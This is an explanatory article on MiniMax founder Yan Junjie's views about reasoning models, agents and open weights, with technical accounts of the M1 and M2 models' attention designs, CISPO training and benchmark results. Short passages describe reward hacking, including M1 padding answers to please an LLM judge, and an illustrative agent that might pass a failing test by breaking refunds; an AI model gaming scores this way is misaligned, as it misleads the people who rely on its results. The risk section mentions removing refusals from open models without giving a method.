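# Yan Junjie on reasoning models and agents: MiniMax-M1 and MiniMax-M2

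## Who is Yan Junjie, and what does he say about reasoning, agents and open models?

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰, born 1989) is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder, chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer of the Shanghai AI company MiniMax. He comes from a small county in Henan province and taught himself advanced calculus in high school. According to a profile by Tech Buzz China (2026), which publishes research on Chinese technology, he earned a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015, held a postdoctoral post at Tsinghua University, and spent about six years at SenseTime, a computer-vision company where he became a vice president.

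Yan left SenseTime in late 2021 to start MiniMax, which makes models for text, video and sound. The company employs about 500 people and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Its slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone". Part of the idea came from his grandfather, who wanted to write a memoir but could not type. Yan thought AI should be able to help but found that the AI of the day could not, according to *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜.

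MiniMax released M1, a reasoning model, in June 2025, and M2, a model for coding and agents, in October 2025. Sternlicht (2025) covered the M1 launch for Fortune on 18 June in *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word, and companies usually charge by the token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and reading the results. If a program keeps crashing, an ordinary chatbot suggests a cause. A reasoning model first works through several possible causes in writing, which may take thousands of tokens. An agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program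 again.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A model has open weights when a company publishes them, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model and train it further. Such a model is not necessarily open source in the usual software sense. Its code and training data may stay private, according to the glossary for *Invest in Progress*, a podcast from the investment trust Scottish Mortgage on which Yan appeared in 2026. The licence determines what users may lawfully do with the weights.

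### Reasoning and agents

Between the two releases, in July 2025, Yan gave a keynote called "Everyone's AI" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In the English transcript that MiniMax (2025) published, he presents AI first of all as a productive force. He said he had once thought of building an app to follow news in the field, but realised an agent would do the job better. He also said that AI by then "supported or generated" over 70% of the code and 90% of the data analysis at MiniMax. That phrase covers both programs written entirely by AI and code written by engineers who accept an occasional AI suggestion.

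In the keynote, Yan discussed reasoning by describing how training has changed. He said that data labellers, who a year earlier supplied models with answers, now teach them how to think. He also discussed reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts towards the attempts that scored well. He said this was already producing strong results in programming tools, agent systems and sandbox games, and he expects progress to continue given "clear goals and rich interaction". Code easily meets this condition because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Yan did not say how far the method extends to tasks for which nobody can write a test.

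By November 2026 he had tied this to the cost of running models. Reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts, and each attempt uses the same computation as answering a customer, so a company that makes answering cheaper can afford more attempts. Yan told the podcast that MiniMax might one day have the world's largest system for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. 字母榜 is right to call this a goal. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that more attempts will keep improving the model, and a rival with far more chips can make just as many attempts by paying more for each one.

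Agents make cost matter even more. Yan said in the keynote that a chatbot conversation in 2024 might have used a few thousand tokens, whereas a single interaction with an agent could use millions. He expected the price per token to keep falling and total use to keep growing.

Yan also predicted in the keynote that no single company would monopolise AI, partly because advanced applications increasingly run on networks of specialised models, which makes it hard for any one model to dominate. This is in some tension with his plan, described in the 2026 interview, to merge MiniMax's best language model and best video model into one system. The two positions are compatible, since a network may include a few broad models alongside many narrow ones. But if merged systems turn out to do most jobs well, one of his reasons for expecting no monopoly will no longer hold.

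MiniMax focused on agents when it launched M2. In its launch post, which does not necessarily reflect Yan's own views, the company described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a force of production" and agents as "an excellent vehicle for it", because agents finish complex tasks independently, while earlier assistants only answered questions. MiniMax said it already used agents internally for jobs ranging from daily programming to screening job applicants' CVs, but that no existing model was good, cheap and fast enough at once for such work. It presented M2 as the solution. At the Shanghai Forum, a MiniMax vice president later described five levels of development, with casual chat as the first and reasoning, which models reached in 2025, as the second.

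Yan has his own, shorter ladder. Turing Post, a newsletter that profiled him after the stock-market listing, reports three stages: AI as a component inside other products, then general models that still fail 20–30% of the time, then models that fail about 3% of the time and reliably beat an average person. A tenfold cut in errors sounds like polish. For agents it is much more than that. Take a task of twenty steps in which any failed step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about one run in ninety, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish more than half. (The sum is an illustration, not Yan's, and it assumes that the agent never notices a mistake.)

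Yan told the podcast that the next frontier for agents is to set their own goals during long tasks and verify their own results. 汤 (2026), in *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, quotes him as saying that this requires real autonomy. He had described a more specific version ten months earlier, in January 2026, when 杨 asked him about the next breakthrough in *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, an interview for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. He named an AI that does AI research, exploring and learning by itself, and added that some in the industry expected disruptive progress of this kind in 2027. He had already hinted in the keynote that better models help the company build better models.

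Yan says AI will have reached AGI when it can develop new theories and when new scientific breakthroughs, in the words that Scottish Mortgage quotes, "mostly depend on AI". This test is better than many because it looks at what happens in the world rather than at an exam score. But it is loose, because "mostly" has no number attached and scientists routinely disagree about who or what deserves credit for a discovery. It also differs from the common definition, which Shen (2026), in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*, gives as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities in all fields. A system that transformed physics could pass Yan's test without meeting that definition. The difference matters because Yan has made two promises that depend on when AGI arrives. In July 2026 he told staff that he would take no salary until then. The other promise concerns open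 models.

### The case for open release

MiniMax kept its models closed for its first few years. It first published weights in January 2025, with the MiniMax-01 family. In an interview from about that time, quoted in KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025), Yan said that given a second chance, "we would have gone open source on day one". Turing Post has a fuller version, in which he attributes the delay to inexperience because MiniMax was his first company.

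Yan argues for open models on competitive grounds. According to Turing Post, he thinks rival models quickly converge in quality because methods spread, while a model's developer community takes much longer to build and to copy. A company that is not clearly first therefore cannot rely on keeping a technical lead secret and needs to give people another reason to choose it. He compares this to phones, where Apple can keep its system closed because it controls the relationship with the user, while the makers of Android needed openness to win adoption and partners. By his own estimate, MiniMax is among the followers, since he puts the best Chinese models slightly behind the best American ones.

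This is a good argument only for a company that is behind, and Yan also wants MiniMax to reach the frontier. If it did, the Android comparison would no longer apply, and a company in first place would have Apple's incentive to keep its models closed. The case for staying open would then have to rest on his other reasons.

One of these is trust. Yan came to think that his team had underrated the value of a technical reputation in a field where progress spreads through shared understanding. Published weights let outsiders test a model on their own problems instead of relying on the maker's claims. They also let a company or a government run the model on its own machines, so that it doesn't have to send private data elsewhere. He told 杨 that releasing models openly had brought Chinese AI attention and trust around the world. All this is plausible, though weights alone reveal little about a model's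 training data, and a reputation for openness depends on the terms of the latest release.

Yan's remaining argument for open models is that outsiders improve them. His example is H3, MiniMax's open video model, rather than M1 or M2. Within two weeks of its release, he told the podcast, developers had built about 300 open models on top of it. The American company fal.ai trained one version further until it could make five seconds of video in three seconds, and someone used the technology to run a 24-hour stream that changes in response to viewers' requests. Yan says MiniMax learns from this work what its model can do and where it falls short.

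That is a weaker kind of help than open-source software projects get. A programmer who fixes a bug in shared code can send the fix back, and the next version includes it. Someone who trains a model further produces a separate model, which the original maker cannot simply merge with its own, so the maker mostly gains knowledge. Yan also says in the KrASIA article that Chinese AI companies have a "massive misconception" that more users make a model improve faster. If he is right, a company loses little by letting people run its model where it cannot see how they use it, and it may learn more from a few hundred inventive developers than from millions of casual chats.

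He also says that openness helps the company earn money by drawing in customers who then pay for MiniMax's hosted service. The accounts are at least consistent with this. Revenue from that service and other business customers rose by 703% in the first half of 2026, to $73.9 million, according to *下跌周期中的MinMax*, an article on the interview from the Chinese business site 钛媒体. But MiniMax also changed its prices, improved its models and introduced a new subscription plan over the same period, and it made an adjusted loss of $293 million. Releasing free weights doesn't guarantee that many people will download them, either. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, MiniMax's page for M2 has shown about 132,000 downloads in a month, while its page for M1-80k, the version of M1 with the longer reasoning limit, has shown 797.

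In the July 2026 memo that Shen reports, Yan promised to give 1% of the company, from his own shares, to a fund for open-source developers. At the November market value 汤 gives, HK$54.9 billion, those shares would be worth about HK$549 million. In the podcast, he also said that MiniMax intends to keep releasing open models until AGI arrives.

Yan says that AGI should belong to everyone, yet his pledge to share ends once AGI exists, which is an odd place to stop. He may well mean to go on sharing afterwards, but he has not promised to.

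### What the licences allow

The word "open" covers quite different terms within the M-series. MiniMax's page for M1 calls the model "open-weight", while its page for M2 says "open source". According to *MiniMax Releases M2.7 Model* (2026), from the technology blog nnewstech, the M2 models before M2.7 came under a modified MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in software, and businesses could use them if they credited MiniMax. But for M2.5, a public catalogue of software licences lists a longer agreement that grants a worldwide, royalty-free but "limited" licence to use, copy, distribute and build on the model. This does not look like a lightly edited MIT licence, so the blog's description may be too simple.

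MiniMax first offered M2.7 only through its paid service, then published the weights in 2026 under new terms. The licence (MiniMax, 2026) allows non-commercial use on MIT-style terms but requires "prior written authorization" for commercial use. M2.7 is therefore not open source in the traditional sense, which includes the freedom to use and redistribute a work commercially. In a Hugging Face thread titled *license*, one developer asked whether using M2.7 to write the code of a commercial application counts as commercial use. The licence's opening line does not answer this question.

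H3 is partly open. 钛媒体 reports that its licence limits where people may use the model and requires MiniMax's written permission for any product built on it with more than $20 million in annual revenue. The outlet also reports that MiniMax keeps the component that interprets complicated mixed inputs on its own servers.

Yan's argument from trust mostly survives these terms, because researchers can still test M2.7 and publish what they find, but his argument from competition is much weaker. A business looking for a model to build on now has to ask MiniMax first, roughly as it would with a closed supplier, and so does the next firm that wants to do for M2.7 what fal.ai did for H3. Yan gave his pledge months after the M2.7 licence appeared, so he seems to be promising to keep publishing weights while leaving himself free to decide what people may do with them. Scottish Mortgage is careful to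 say only that MiniMax lets others run and modify its weights without charge "in many cases".

In October 2026 MiniMax announced that it had completed an export registration with China's Ministry of Commerce, covering the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and future models. Because the company needs such a registration, Yan and MiniMax cannot promise on their own authority to publish every model up to AGI.

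### Risk

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. If a company finds that its hosted model helps people write malicious software, it can change the model, watch for abuse and close accounts. It has no such control over copies on other people's machines. Users can also train an open model further to remove its refusals, with the same methods that others use to improve it. The 300 models derived from H3 show how fast outsiders can alter a released model, and nothing in the process favours good changes over bad ones. A licence gives the company a legal claim only against people it can identify.

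Defenders of open release can reply that the danger depends on how capable the model is, and that a model well behind the best closed ones adds little to what an attacker already has. They can also argue that outside researchers find flaws that a company would miss or keep quiet. The first reply gets weaker as open models improve, and Yan plans to keep improving them until AGI.

Yan does not make either reply in the keynote, in 杨's interview or in 字母榜's and 汤's long accounts of the podcast. Misuse does not come up in any of them. His questioners are partly responsible, since 杨 asked about a financial bubble and competition with America, and Burns, whose trust holds MiniMax shares, pressed him about losses. In the keynote Yan does use the word "alignment", which safety researchers use for making an AI system pursue what people intend, but he means that companies train models for different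 strengths, such as reliability or imagination, and that this keeps the market varied. MiniMax's engineers do meet the safety researchers' technical problem in their daily work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence with Everyone*, Olive Song, a senior MiniMax researcher, talks about reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the score without doing the task.

The danger that Yan does talk about is concentrated control. He told the podcast that AGI is too important to belong to a single company, country or organisation, and that the users, developers and researchers who helped models grow should share in what the models can do. He had said much the same in the keynote, and he described AGI to 杨 as infrastructure for all humanity. The concern is serious, and open weights address part of it, because a government or a dominant firm cannot easily switch off a model that thousands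 of people already hold. Yan values open weights because no single party controls them, but that is also the objection to them, and he has not said what should happen when somebody ought to be able to stop a released model. The question will be harder to answer for the agents he hopes to build, which would set their own goals and check their own work.

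## How did MiniMax-M1 make long reasoning cheaper?

MiniMax designed M1 to reduce the computation needed for long answers, both for users and for the practice attempts that Yan wants more of. It changed the attention mechanism, which determines how fast computation grows as a text gets longer, and the learning algorithm, which determines how much the model learns from each attempt.

### Attention

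Most language models use full attention, which compares every token with every earlier one. A model that is 60,000 tokens into a proof can therefore still use a condition from the first line of the question. But the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons in each layer of the model, while a text 80 times as long needs about 3.2 billion, or 6,400 times as many. This is a serious problem for a reasoning model, which improves by using more test-time compute (the computation a model does while answering), mostly to write more tokens.

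MiniMax's alternative comes from the model underneath M1, which the company described in *MiniMax-01* (2025). For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. Full attention scores the newest query against every earlier key, turns the scores into percentages with a function called softmax, and mixes the values in those proportions. Softmax needs all the scores together, so the model has to go back over the whole text for every new token. Linear attention leaves softmax out. The model can then multiply keys and values first and keep only a running total:

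$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = q_t^\top S_t$$

Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the key, value and query of token $t$, $S_t$ is a table of numbers, and $o_t$ is the layer's output. (The formula leaves out some scaling steps.) Each new token adds to the table, and multiplying the table by the token's query gives the output. The table has 128 by 128 entries for each of the layer's 64 attention heads, whether the text has ten tokens or a million, so the computation per token stays the same.

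The running total slows training because each step has to wait for the one before it, and graphics chips are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Lightning attention, MiniMax's version of linear attention, addresses this by splitting the text into blocks. It compares tokens directly within each block, where there are few of them, and uses the running total for everything in earlier blocks.

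A fixed-size table cannot hold every detail of a long text. MiniMax found that models with only lightning attention did about as well as ordinary ones on most tests but poorly at finding one planted sentence in a long document. So it put one full-attention block after every seven lightning blocks, which gives ten full-attention layers out of 80. Among models with a billion parameters, this hybrid scored 95.7 on the planted-sentence test. The best rival design, in which most layers attended only to a window of recent tokens, scored 53.9. The comparison covered only small models and a simple kind of retrieval, and MiniMax went back to full attention for M2 a few months later.

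The hybrid reduces the quadratic part of attention's computation but doesn't eliminate it. By the formula in *MiniMax-01*, attention takes $n/6d$ times as much computation as the rest of the model with full attention, but only $n/48d$ times as much in the hybrid, where $n$ is the length of the text and $d$ is the width of the model. M1's width is 6,144, so at 80,000 tokens full attention would take about twice as much computation as the rest of the model, while the hybrid's attention takes about a quarter as much. The hybrid therefore reduces total computation by roughly 60% at 80,000 tokens, but by only about 30% at 20,000.

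M1 also reduces computation outside attention. It is a mixture of experts. Part of each layer consists of 32 separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token. Only 45.9 billion of M1's 456 billion parameters, called the active parameters, process a given token.

MiniMax compared M1 with DeepSeek-R1, the best-known open reasoning model of early 2025. It calculated that M1 needs less than 50% of R1's computation to generate 64,000 tokens and about 25% to generate 100,000. These theoretical figures count only arithmetic operations. Chips also spend time moving data, so a user's bill may not fall by as much. The advantage also depends on long outputs. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, fewer than M1, so M1 probably does more arithmetic for a short answer.

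### CISPO

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets that advantage. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

Writing the answers is often the slowest part of training, so engineers use each batch of answers for several updates. MiniMax used 16. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. The training algorithm corrects for this with a ratio $r$, each token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was written. Older methods, namely PPO and its descendants GRPO and DAPO, also use the ratio to keep the model from changing too much based on old data.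 Once a token in a good answer has become more than about 1.2 times as likely, the model stops learning from it until the next batch.

The limit affects rare tokens most because their probabilities have the most room to multiply. A word with a probability of 1% can easily triple, while one at 60% can never reach a ratio above 1.67. MiniMax found that the rare tokens included "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark the point where the model goes back to check its reasoning. Under GRPO, these words did not contribute to updates after the first, and long reasoning failed to develop.

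MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, caps the ratio and keeps the token. It maximises the average of this quantity over all the tokens in a group of answers:

$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(r,\,c)\big)\times A\times \log p$$

Here $r$ is the token's ratio, $c$ is the cap, $A$ is the advantage, and $p$ is the probability that the current model gives to the token. "sg", for "stop-gradient", means training treats the capped ratio as a fixed number. The ratio scales the push on each token, but the push comes from the logarithm, so a token still affects training when its ratio is capped. MiniMax's general formula also has a lower bound on the ratio, but the company did not apply one to M1.

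Suppose the model wrote "Wait" when its probability was 1%, the answer turned out to be right with an advantage of +1, and an early update raised the probability to 3%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 3. PPO and GRPO take the smaller of 3 × 1 and 1.2 × 1, which is 1.2. Small changes to the model's weights don't change that value, so the gradient is zero and the token contributes nothing more to training on this batch. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28, but the gradient is still zero. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a paper on bargaining between language models, uses CISPO with a cap of 5. With that cap, the token keeps its full weight of 3, and training keeps making "Wait" more likely. At a ratio of 9, the token would still count, with a weight of 5.

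To test CISPO separately from M1's unusual attention, MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary open model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems with CISPO and with DAPO. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half the training steps. The design is fair, but the test covered only one model and one small exam, and MiniMax ran it on its own algorithm.

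Other groups have since got similar results with smaller margins. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. CISPO clearly beat DAPO when they changed only the algorithm. DAPO reached about the same final score as CISPO within their best recipe, but learned less efficiently. In *DISPO*, Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 and measured 55.4% for CISPO, 50.2% for DAPO and 61.0% for their own variant, which sets separate caps for right and wrong answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO was slightly ahead of CISPO on two of five tests.

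The two groups disagree about how sensitive CISPO is to its cap. Khatri and colleagues saw no real difference between caps of 4, 5 and 8, but Karaman and colleagues saw training collapse unless they set the cap at around 100, which is high enough to hardly limit anything. MiniMax never published its own value, so outsiders can't check which finding is closer to M1. Reflection can also develop under the older rule. DeepSeek used GRPO, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) records a five- to sevenfold rise in words such as "wait" and "mistake" during training. MiniMax found the problem especially marked in its hybrid design, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) confirms that it still kept CISPO for the next generation.

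### Getting the run to work

At first the rewards did not grow. A training system uses one program to write answers quickly and another to compute updates, and both should give a token the same probability, but in M1 the probabilities differed. If one program gives a token a probability of 2% and the other gives it 3%, the ratio between them is 1.5 before the model has learned anything. MiniMax's engineers checked the model layer by layer and traced the mismatch to the output layer, where very large numbers were losing precision. After they switched that layer to 32-bit arithmetic, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose from about 0.9 to about 0.99, and the rewards began to grow.

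MiniMax had not seen this fault in smaller models with ordinary attention. But when Khatri and colleagues tried the fix on such a model, the score they projected for unlimited training rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The fix made little difference once they had adopted CISPO and their other improvements, so the fix and CISPO may partly solve the same problem.

Most of the training problems had answers that a program could check. They included about 50,000 mathematics problems, 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming-contest problems and several thousand real software bugs, which the model had to fix in a sandbox until the tests passed. For another 25,000 general tasks, MiniMax used a second model as the judge, but it rated long answers higher even when they were no better. A reasoning model trained against such a judge learns to pad its answers, a form of reward hacking that also uses more compute.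 MiniMax watched for answers that grew longer without improving and recalibrated the judge whenever it found them.

In the first run, MiniMax limited answers to 40,000 tokens. It then raised the limit in steps to 48,000, 56,000, 64,000, 72,000 and finally 80,000, each time waiting until the text was stable and the longest 1% of answers were close to the current limit. Late in each stage, the ends of long answers became garbled. Wrong answers were growing longer faster than right ones, so the last part of the window contained mostly failures, and the model learned mostly from penalties there. MiniMax rebalanced how much long and short answers counted and lowered CISPO's cap. It also cut off any answer in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 99%, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

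### The $534,700 figure

MiniMax announced that the "entire reinforcement learning phase" took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost $534,700 in rent, a tenth of what it had expected. The cost is consistent with the chip time, since three weeks on 512 chips is about 258,000 GPU-hours. That makes the rent $2.07 per GPU-hour, close to the $2 that DeepSeek assumes in its cost estimates.

But the figure covers only the last stage of training. Before that, MiniMax had trained the base model on a cluster of between 1,500 and 2,500 H800s, trained it further on 7.5 trillion tokens rich in science, code and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on worked examples of long reasoning. MiniMax gives no price for these stages, but the cost of training on the 7.5 trillion tokens can be roughly estimated. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. With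 the chips at 40% of their peak speed, that would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours and cost about $3 million at the same rent, more than five times the price of the reinforcement learning. This estimate excludes salaries and failed experiments.

Fortune compared the $534,700 with industry estimates of over $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4o, which produced the "200x" in its headline. That compares one stage of M1's training with all of GPT-4o's. DeepSeek's figures for R1 are a much better comparison because they also leave out the base model. They come to 147,000 H800 GPU-hours and $294,000, so M1's final stage cost about 1.8 times as much as R1's. That was not a new low for reasoning models, though it was cheap for training with answers of up to 80,000 tokens. The long answers explain some of the difference, and they would have cost more without lightning attention.

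### The scores of June 2025

MiniMax published M1 in two versions, M1-40k and M1-80k, named after their output limits. M1-40k is a snapshot from partway through the training of M1-80k. The table compares some of the results MiniMax reported for M1 at launch with its figures for DeepSeek-R1-0528, the version of R1 that DeepSeek had released a few weeks earlier. Newer models have long since surpassed M1's results.

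| Test | What it measures | M1-40k | M1-80k | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 83.3 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 62.3 | 65.0 | 73.1 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 80.1 | 86.8 | 95.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 55.6 | 56.0 | 57.6 |
| OpenAI-MRCR (128k) | finding items in long texts | 76.1 | 73.4 | 51.5 |
| TAU-bench airline | customer service with tools | 60.0 | 62.0 | 53.5 |
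| TAU-bench retail | customer service with tools | 67.8 | 63.5 | 63.9 |

M1-80k scored well below R1-0528 on competition mathematics and coding, and well above it on long texts. Its SWE-bench score of 56.0 leaves out 14 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on MiniMax's systems. If M1 had failed all 14, the score would have been about 54.4.

M1-80k beat M1-40k on 13 of MiniMax's 17 tests, tied on one and lost on three. The company takes this as confirmation that more thinking helps. Most of the gains are small, though, and only the one on the logic puzzles is large. The rise on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem out of 30, and the rise on SWE-bench to about two bugs.

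M1-80k scored lower than M1-40k on TAU-bench retail and on both versions of the long-text test. In TAU-bench, the model plays a customer-service agent that has to look up orders and follow the shop's rules while talking to a simulated customer. M1-40k solved 78 of the 115 retail tasks and M1-80k solved 73, a gap small enough to be luck. The extra training may also have made the model worse at these tasks, since MiniMax had shifted the later stages towards hard mathematics and code. M1-80k differs from M1-40k in both its training and its limit on answer length, so the scores don't show which caused the drop, if either did. Running M1-80k with its answers cut off at 40,000 tokens would separate the two effects, but MiniMax did not report such a test.

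## How does MiniMax-M2 work as an agent?

MiniMax built M2 because no existing model suited its agents. In the launch post, MiniMax calls the balance of performance, price and speed an almost "impossible triangle". The best foreign models were expensive and slow, and the Chinese ones were cheaper but weaker. An agent calls the model again after every tool result, so in a task of 100 steps the user waits for the model 100 times.

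### A smaller model

M2 is a mixture of experts, like M1. It has 229.9 billion parameters, about half as many as M1, and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token, about a fifth as many as M1 uses. Its router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, compared with two of 32 larger experts in M1. This raises the number of possible combinations from 496 to more than 400 trillion, so the model can match its experts to the text more finely.

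MiniMax tested the idea on small models with 2 billion active parameters. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, using eight of 128 small experts instead of two of 32 large ones raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 19.6 to 24.1, and the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 29.7 to 32.5. General knowledge barely improved. The models had the same total size and the same number of active parameters, so the gains required no extra computation.

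M2 also has three small add-on modules that predict the next few tokens. The main model checks these predictions in one pass and discards the wrong ones, which speeds up writing without changing the quality of the text. On its page for M2, MiniMax argues that the small number of active parameters shortens each cycle of running and testing code, and lets users run more agents on the same budget. Having few active parameters doesn't reduce the memory M2 needs, since the machine still has to hold all 229.9 billion parameters.

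### Back to full attention

MiniMax designed M1's hybrid attention for very long texts, which agents produce, yet M2 uses full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* When MiniMax developed the model M1 is built on, the hybrid matched full attention on the standard tests of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. An agent might have to connect an error message to a function, the function to a setting, and the setting to a file it read 50,000 tokens earlier.

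MiniMax wrote new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to do as well as full attention. But Sun did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in bigger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses nobody had looked for.

The software for linear attention was also immature. Each time an agent calls the model, it sends the whole history again, so companies avoid a lot of repeated computation by storing the calculations for text the model has already processed. Engineers still had to work out how to do this well with linear attention, which is more sensitive to rounding errors. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but Sun argues that MiniMax could not yet get that benefit in a working service.

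MiniMax also tried a different hybrid for M2 that used sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The table shows some of the results. The RULER scores are from models before fine-tuning, and the other scores are from models after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

| Test | What it measures | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
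|---|---|---|---|
| RULER CWE (32K tokens) | finding the most common words in a long text | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER CWE (128K tokens) | the same, in a longer text | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench telecom | customer support with tools | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail | customer support with tools | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| XBench-ds | research on the web | 58.0 | 63.0 |

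The hybrid did clearly worse than full attention at 128,000 tokens. Its results on agent tests were mixed. It fixed about 22 fewer bugs out of 500 but did better at retail support and web research. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, calls the result "more nuanced than a simple win for full attention", which seems right. MiniMax cared most about long tasks, and the hybrid was usually worse at those.

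None of these tests involved lightning attention. MiniMax has not published a similar comparison for M1's design at M2's size, so the case against that design depends on Sun's account. The sliding-window models were also at a disadvantage, because MiniMax had started training them with full attention and converted them later. Sun thinks a model develops, early in training, the parts of its attention that search distant text, and that later training can hardly change them. A model that used sliding windows from the start might have done better.

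Many people online nevertheless took M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. Within days, tscholak (2025) objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this. tscholak had a stake in the question because his or her team was building hybrid models. But the objection was correct, since Sun had written that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention.

By June 2026 MiniMax had dropped full attention again, in its next generation, M3. *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, by Lai, Xu and colleagues including Sun (2026), describes the method M3 uses, which divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a small add-on called the index quickly scores every earlier token and ranks each block by its highest-scoring token. The model then applies ordinary attention to 16 blocks, at most 2,048 tokens, always including the block it is writing. Unlike lightning attention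 or a sliding window, sparse attention keeps the whole text but applies attention only to selected parts.

At a million tokens, this reduces the computation for attention by a factor of 28.4. The index still has to score every earlier token, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. The paper's formula gives 28.4 if the index uses lists of 128 numbers, as the main attention does. In that case, the reduction can't exceed a factor of 32 at any text length.

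Lai and colleagues converted a full-attention model with 109 billion parameters to the new method and tested both versions at 128,000 tokens. The sparse model scored 72.1 on RULER, against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 on HELMET, another long-text test, against 46.5. It lost only 1.4 points on RULER's word-counting tasks. This worked far better than converting to sliding windows, perhaps because the parts of the model that search distant text could still do so. But these quality tests stop at about an eighth of the length where the paper reports its largest saving, and Lai and colleagues say they still have a gap to close in long-text retrieval.

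### Interleaved thinking

M2 alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and keeps its earlier reasoning in the context for later steps. This is interleaved thinking. A run looks like this:

$$r_1, a_1, o_1, r_2, a_2, o_2, \dots$$

Here $r$ is a passage of reasoning, $a$ is an action such as running a program, and $o$ is the result. When the model writes $r_3$, it can read everything that came before. Many applications delete the old reasoning and send only the actions and results back to the model.

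Suppose an agent has to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. It reads the logs and reasons that either the "Pay" button sends two requests or the server repeats a payment that has already gone through. It also notes that the refund program depends on the format of the payment numbers, so the repair must not change that format. It tests the button, sees one request per click, and rules the button out. Then it finds the fault in the server code and adds a check for repeated payments. One test now fails because the check also blocks customers who want to buy the same thing twice. With its earlier reasoning still in the context, the agent can go straight to refining the check, and it still has the note about not changing the payment number format.

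Without that reasoning, the context shows that a click sent one request but not why the agent checked this. The agent may test the button again. It may also get the failing test to pass by changing the payment numbers, which breaks refunds. A good model can often reconstruct the missing reasoning from the commands and results, but doing so uses more tokens and may introduce mistakes.

MiniMax (2025) published scores for M2 with and without its earlier reasoning a week after the launch:

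| Test | What it measures | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-Bench | customer support with tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | research questions for an assistant | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | research on the web | 72.0 | 66.0 |

The gain on bug fixing is only 2.2 points, or 11 bugs out of 500. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes the gains as particularly large in web research and software engineering but gives no numbers for this comparison. The table supports that description only for web research. The gain on bug fixing may be small because edited files and test results already preserve much of an agent's progress, while a web search leaves less behind. The largest gain, on τ²-Bench, probably covers only the telecom part, since MiniMax's page for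 M2 lists 87 for telecom and 77.2 for the whole benchmark.

MiniMax trained M2 with its earlier reasoning in place, so removing that reasoning puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The scores show that M2 depends on its earlier reasoning, but not how well it would have done if MiniMax had trained it to work without that reasoning.

OpenAI's Chat Completions, a popular interface for connecting applications to models, had no way to send a model's reasoning back to it, so M2 performed worse for developers who used it like any other model. MiniMax added a separate field for the reasoning to its own service and helped other companies support it.

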